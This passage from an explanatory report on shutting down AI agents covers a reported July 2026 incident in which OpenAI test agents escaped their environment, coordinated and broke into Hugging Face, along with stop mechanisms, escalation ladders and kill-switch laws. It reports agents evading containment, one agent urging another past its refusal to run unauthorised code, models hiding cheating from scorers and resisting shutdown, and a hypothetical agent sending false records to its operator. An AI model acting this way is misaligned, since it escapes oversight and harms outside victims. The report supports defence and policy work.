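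Under the second requirement, a company can close such a gap by slowing the agent or by holding back its outputs until they are reviewed. If the company will accept only ten unreviewed actions in half an hour, it can limit the agent to one action every three minutes, but a task of 900 actions then takes 45 hours instead of 30 minutes. If the agent instead works at full speed on a copy and the company releases the result after the review, the task takes about an hour in all. Holding back outputs is therefore much faster for writing code, but it does not work for a job such as repairing a running server, where the agent has to see the effect of each step before it takes the next.

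Both remedies depend on somebody reviewing the work. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic document that describes human review of roughly thirty summaries a week. At that rate, people never see most of what an agent does, however short the delay, so the company depends on the automatic monitor to choose the right cases for review.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and that 700 joined the attack. The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives the time of the last recorded action.

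| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds signs of a break-in and takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face |
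| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new security alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model family involved |

More than 11 days and 17 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the point when OpenAI began stopping the tests. The last alert came five and a half hours before the end of that period, so detection took about 98% of the time. In those final hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account.

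Better detection would not have been enough, because the monitoring tool had worked on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal data, and the staff who investigated decided to let the test continue. An internal team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

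OpenAI discovered the intrusion a week after Hugging Face stopped it, counting from the last recorded action. The often-quoted figure of four days starts from the announcement on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies found that they had been investigating the same stolen credentials. Meanwhile, the agents had continued to break into OpenAI's systems, where Hugging Face could not stop them.

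Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. Together, the agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, and activity peaked sharply on the third day. A person could read a single action in 22 seconds but could hardly judge the combined effect of thousands.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion and that the company's own agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers. Finding such a model during an attack takes time, and Hugging Face advises others to have one ready. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed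 its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI now calls for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An exchange on the agents' message board shows why. One agent paused after producing reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A reviewer working half an hour behind would have seen the message only after the deadline had passed.

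During its July tests, OpenAI left some of its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but a test on a known attack cannot show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary work.

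Telling the victim late also lengthens the response. Suppose an agent breaches a hospital's records in June and the agent's developer does not tell the hospital until September. Unless the hospital detects the breach itself, its staff have no reason for at least two months to check the records or change the passwords. The developer still needs to tell the hospital after the agent is stopped, because someone may already have copied data or passwords.

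### What keeps running after a stop

An agent's activity can continue in several ways after its program ends, even within a single company. The table draws largely on Carlucci and colleagues' list of ways a stop can fail.

| What remains | How the activity continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Programs that the agent started outlive it | A shutdown that covers everything the agent started |
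| Scheduled tasks | A deletion set for midnight still happens | Cancelling the schedule |
| Live credentials | A password or access token still works, even after the company has changed the agent's permissions | Cancelling it at every service that accepts it |
| Copies elsewhere | The agent has moved, or also runs on other computers | Finding and stopping each copy |
| Work already delivered | Automated systems have picked up faulty code | Tracing the code and reversing its effects |

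On 9 July, agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens valid for one year. Ten days later, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. They could have done this even if OpenAI had already halted all the earlier agents.

The most direct way to shut down sub-agents is to have each agent pass a shutdown signal to the agents it started. But an agent that has crashed passes nothing on, and even if each handover works 99% of the time, a signal that has to pass through five levels reaches only about 95% of the agents at the bottom. A central register of running agents avoids this because the operator can signal each one directly, provided that no agent can start another without registering it.

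A fixed lifespan stops an agent even when no shutdown signal reaches it. If an agent's permission to run expires after ten minutes unless the operator renews it, an agent that acts every two seconds can take at most 300 actions after the last renewal. The renewal must come from outside the agent, since an agent that could renew its own permission could run indefinitely. The July agents often worked in short-lived environments, but they left notes that let other agents continue their work. The lifespan therefore has to apply to an agent's files, tokens and scheduled tasks as well as to the agent itself.

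The third limit is a cap on how many agents can run at once. If every new agent may start three more, one agent can have 363 descendants after five rounds. With a cap of 20 agents and the ten-minute lifespan, the group can take at most 6,000 actions after the last renewal, as long as nobody replaces the expired agents. A cap also makes it easier to check that all the agents have stopped, but it makes large jobs take longer.

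These limits work best where one organisation controls every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish that situation from two harder ones. Organisations that share a platform have to agree on common rules. On the open internet, there is no central authority. A company can stop its own agent and refuse to accept a supplier's result, but it needs the supplier's help to stop a supplier's agent that is still carrying out the company's request.

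### A stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which some AI models resisted shutdown in tests. A shutdown mechanism must therefore work without the agent's cooperation. This is good practice even for an agent that never resists, because a frozen program cannot respond to a request to close.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest three ways to stop an agent from outside: ending its program through the computer that runs it, cutting its network connection and cancelling its credentials. Whatever stops the agent also has to be out of its reach. They cite OpenAI, which acknowledges that its internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and might try to change it.

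Stopping an agent from outside can itself cause damage. If the stop comes after the agent has deleted an old file but before it has saved the new version, both are lost. Warning the agent gives it time to finish, but also time to take one last harmful action. One compromise is to cut off the agent's network access and revoke its credentials, give it ten seconds to save its work, and then end the program. An agent that acts every two seconds could take five more actions in that time, but they would affect only the isolated machine.

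This order is safe only if cutting the connection does not leave a job half done on another computer. Database designers solve a similar problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none does. An agent that makes its changes this way is safer to interrupt. But an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an e-mail, so these do not fit into a transaction.

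### From monitoring to cutting the power

When a company cannot or will not stop its own agent, others may have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps. The table follows the paper's steps, actors and reasons for failure, and adds rough time estimates for comparison.

| Step | Who acts | Time it might take | Why it may fail |
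|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the company using the agent | Seconds to days | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the network or cancel credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Minutes, if they know which credentials the agent has | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Minutes to hours, or days to find every copy | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
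| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours, or days with a court order | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Hours to days | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Hours to days, plus the life of the backup power | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

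The times for the third step vary most. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a model that the company controlled and offered to the public, according to a news report that Perez cites. OpenAI also controlled its models, but it did not find the last version of the family involved in the Hugging Face incident until 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the tests.

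Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the early steps fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. Nobody has a full list of its credentials, and the original developer cannot control the adapted agent or the computers it runs on. The remaining options are to persuade or compel the data centre, or to cut its connections or power.

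Each step is less precise and more costly than the one before, so trying them in order makes sense when there is time. But if detection takes half an hour, cancelling credentials another hour, contacting the developer four hours and obtaining a court order two days, the agent has more than 53 hours before the fourth step takes effect. Officials can shorten this by preparing the slow steps while others try the quick ones. For example, they might locate the hardware and draft the court papers before they know whether cancelling credentials has worked. Some of that work will be wasted, but this does far less harm than losing two days.

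Even the final step, cutting the power, may not stop the agent quickly. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut an agent's power both quickly and lawfully, and that disconnecting a data centre from the grid is at best a weak backstop. Finding the right building may also be hard. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an agent could be in many smaller, less visible places.

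The ladder also works only if the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If officials need six hours to find and shut each site and the agent needs one hour to start at a new one, it can open six sites for each one they close. Stopping it, like stopping self-copying malware, would then require a measure that reaches many sites at once, such as cancelling a credential they all depend on. Officials would need to have that measure ready before the agent spreads, because they could not design it in an hour.

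A capable agent could cause several steps of a shutdown to fail together. It could deceive its overseers about what it is doing, persuade a manager not to act, or compromise the system that carries out the order. Planners therefore cannot multiply the chances of each step failing as if the failures were independent. If each of four steps failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail once in 10,000 cases, but an agent deliberately causing the failures could make this far more common.

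### Accidents and adversaries

Colgan and colleagues sort responses by where someone applies the stop, while Gruetzemacher sorts loss of control by its cause, as either accidental or adversarial. Accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact, for example when many agents compete for the same resources faster than people can intervene. Adversarial loss of control occurs when an AI system intentionally works against human control. Gruetzemacher divides each kind into three classes of severity.

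| Class | Accidental: automatic circuit breakers | Adversarial: deliberate escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of selected systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

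Circuit breakers act quickly and allow a quick restart, like a pause in share trading. They suit accidents because breaking the connection ends the problem. An adversary adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that someone authorises deliberately and keeps in place until the threat is gone. If the restrictions end sooner, dormant copies might start up again.

Responders may not know which kind of incident has begun. Gruetzemacher's framework covers only catastrophes. The July incident was not one, but it shows the problem on a small scale. The agents' unplanned cooperation fits the accidental type. Their efforts to get around controls, and some models' attempts to hide cheating from the test's scoring system, look more like the adversarial type. Gruetzemacher accepts that the types can overlap. Hugging Face had to act before it knew whose agents were attacking or why.

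It is therefore sensible to use the automatic breaker first, whatever the cause, and to determine the cause before restarting. The company loses some working time if the problem was an accident, but if it mistakes an adversary for an accident, a quick restart gives the agents another chance. OpenAI's restart on 7 July had much the same effect, although the company had repaired the faults it knew about.

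For the highest class, Gruetzemacher expects enormous harm from the response, since cutting power can endanger people who depend on medical equipment. Preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup electricity would reduce that harm and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time. But backup electricity also keeps data centres running when the grid is off, so these preparations have to protect hospitals and water supplies without making it even harder to switch off the computers that officials need to stop.

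## What laws require of a stop

Officials who want to stop an AI system need legal authority as well as a working switch. A law can specify whether a system must have a stop mechanism, who may use it, how fast it must work and when the system may run again. The table compares three laws and one bill on these points.

| Law or bill | Must a stop exist? | Who may use it? | How fast must it work? | When may the system run again? |
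|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, in high-risk systems | The person assigned to oversee the system | No time given | No rule |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, with few exceptions | People near the machine, or a remote supervisor | "As quickly as possible" for emergency stops | After someone releases the emergency stop and then starts the machine separately |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The science minister may recommend one | The head of any central government agency may request its use | No time given | No rule |
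| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes, in the largest commercial systems | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | No time given | No rule |

### The European Union

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the person overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build the stop. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign someone to oversee it.

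These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them. Under the new timetable, providers do not have to build a stop button until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Perez points out that no public authority may shut down a system directly. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. A deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend its own use, but other deployers can keep using it.

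The duty to build the stop can also pass to a company that cannot carry it out. If a software firm puts its name on another company's high-risk system, the firm legally becomes the provider, even if the original developer still runs the model on its own servers. The developer must then give the firm information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this help for certifying the system, not for stopping it.

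The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as driverless tractors. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is off.

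This is stricter than the AI Act because the machine cannot run without the means to supervise it. But the regulation sets no time limit for the supervisor's response. A machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 metres if its supervisor takes ten seconds to react, so it has to rely on its own sensors to stop near people. The regulation therefore requires these machines to work in an enclosed area, to detect people and obstacles, or both.

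### Korea

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one that it never installed. The power to order a shutdown is also spread across the whole central government, and no office is responsible for watching for emergencies. Perez finds it hard to see how this could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision about funding research into it.

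### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

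Such a company would have to be able to stop its model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a system sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, so the Secretary could act before any harm occurred.

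Under such an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this by audit or inspection. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes events during structured testing, and that the breach began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. Arguably the exclusion would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. The sponsors could settle this in the text so that officials don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

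In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two other bills from September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency develop standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, which Representative Tom Kean introduced.

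### Deadlines in days, not seconds

None of these four texts gives a maximum time for a stop to take effect. Most deadlines in AI law are for reports, paperwork and appeals.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | In California, a developer tells an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (New York follows in 2027) |
| 96 hours | In California, a provider revokes the licence of a customer that has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content |
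| 15 days | Under the US bill, a company reports an incident |
| 15 working days, at most | In the EU, a company corrects, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules and presents a risk |

Deadlines of 24 hours or 15 days may suit a biased hiring program, which does its damage over months, but they are far too long for an agent that is deleting files. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 43,200 actions in 24 hours and 648,000 in 15 days.

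Lawmakers have a good reason not to set a single stopping time for all systems, because one second would be needlessly strict for a program that drafts letters and too slow for some machinery. They could require each provider to estimate how quickly its system could cause harm, show that the stop is faster, and test the stop. Under the AI Act, providers must already assess the measures for human oversight in their technical file, so the EU could add the stopping time to that file. A law can also secure a fast response without setting a time. The US market access rule, for example, requires automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange.

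### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and internationally. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

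Of these, only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The rest restrict a service or its use, for example by suspending a chatbot or revoking a customer's licence. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system, and the competent agency can also order a suspension.

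An agent depends on its model, tools, servers, processors and power supply, which different companies may control. None of the seven instruments provides for stopping several of these together, specifies the order in which to stop them, or sets out who may approve a restart and on what evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that commit them to delaying development or release in some circumstances, but not to stopping a model already running.

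The count depends on what the survey includes. Thirteen of the 40 laws are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a binding stop. Counting them as one entry would raise the share of laws with binding stops from 18% to 25%. The survey also leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, which contain some of the strongest powers, including the one California used to suspend Cruise's permits. So although laws written for AI contain little about stopping AI systems, governments can still stop some of them under other laws.

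### What stopped harmful systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, and Perez used 80 of them to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez set rules for resolving disagreements and personally decided the hardest cases. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

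Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic or built-in technical stop halted the system in only 32.

The study assessed whether a stop had been possible in each incident without one. In 340 cases, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was feasible, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. The last two columns of the table divide these 632 cases. "Agentic" here means that a system pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, as a self-driving car does.

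| System | Incidents | Share with a stop | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive (helps a person decide) | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

Legal authority to stop a system was usually missing when the harm was economic, social or caused by false information. American courts used the COMPAS program for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, despite evidence of racial bias. They could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. When the harm was physical, what was usually missing was the technology to stop a system in time. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and drove under it, killing the driver. A legal power to order a stop could not have helped in the moments before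 the crash.

Agentic systems were stopped most often, perhaps because they were more dangerous or because institutions were warier of them; the data cannot show which. Few of these systems were programs like the one at PocketOS. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. The study found only two examples of a system resisting a stop in 1,213 cases, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022.

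The share of all harmful AI systems that run unchecked may be lower than the study's 80%, because a stop that works before anyone notices a problem is unlikely to reach a public database. But the study also counts some stops that came too late to prevent the harm, such as Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian, so it shows how often something halted a system, not how often the stop was fast enough.

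The finding that authority was missing more often than technology is less certain. The two models' answers matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was possible. Their instructions also included a rule to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. Leaving those cases out would cut the legal share from 80% to 58%. The pattern for agentic systems does not depend on this rule in the same way, but it comes from only 35 cases.

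### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

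Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take the public model down. It restored full access 19 days later, on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

The order is a useful test case for the four questions. Anthropic could cut off access, although no AI law required it to keep that ability. The Commerce Department acted under export controls, not a law about stopping AI. The order set a tight deadline, but no law specified conditions for the models' return. The government and Anthropic worked these out during the shutdown.

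The 90 minutes are a poor guide to how fast officials could stop a rogue agent. Anthropic controlled the models, cooperated and only had to block its customers. The 90 minutes also exclude any time between the discovery of the danger and the government's demand.

The withdrawal also went further than the order required, because Anthropic could not tell which users it had to exclude. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that ability would not have helped unless Anthropic also knew which accounts belonged to foreign nationals.

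### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of such a power argue that companies should not be the only ones able to decide whether to stop a system, because a company gains from keeping its system running while outsiders may bear much of the harm. Only OpenAI could halt the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and its staff let them continue after an early warning. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

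A public authority could also make several companies act together. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a voluntary group to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

Critics worry that officials will stop the wrong system, since officials usually know less about a system than its developer does. Anthropic argued in June that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department replied.

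Some unnecessary shutdowns are acceptable if the possible harm is great enough. If a shutdown costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the danger is real, it is worth ordering when the chance of that danger is above 5%. Mistaken shutdowns cost less when they are short. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

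A government might also abuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised it. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to allow this because it covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition includes a coding agent that tidies a file without being asked. The bill does require a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it makes court review possible.

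The risk of abuse exists even without a shutdown law, because officials can already use other laws. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the June order showed that the government has enormous power but no coherent framework for when to use it. A clear statute could limit that power, but only if officials had to use it instead of looser laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls in place, so an administration could still choose whichever law required less justification.

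Even a justified shutdown can harm people who depend on the system. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients could lose it without warning. The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service during an interruption. They would have to pay for staff and training that seem unnecessary on most days.

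Attackers might also try to use the switch. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A shutdown mechanism therefore has to verify who sent the command, using a check that is separate from the agent. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, treats the switch as the greater danger. That is plausible for a single switch that turns off many essential services at once, but much less so for one that suspends a few accounts.

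Neither side has settled the details. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

A government order will be too slow for many failures, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The power to issue one is better suited to incidents that last for days, like the one in July, or to a company that refuses to act. For faster failures, the law has to require protection beforehand. The bill takes a step toward this by directing the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a system before an incident occurs, if there is credible evidence of a risk.
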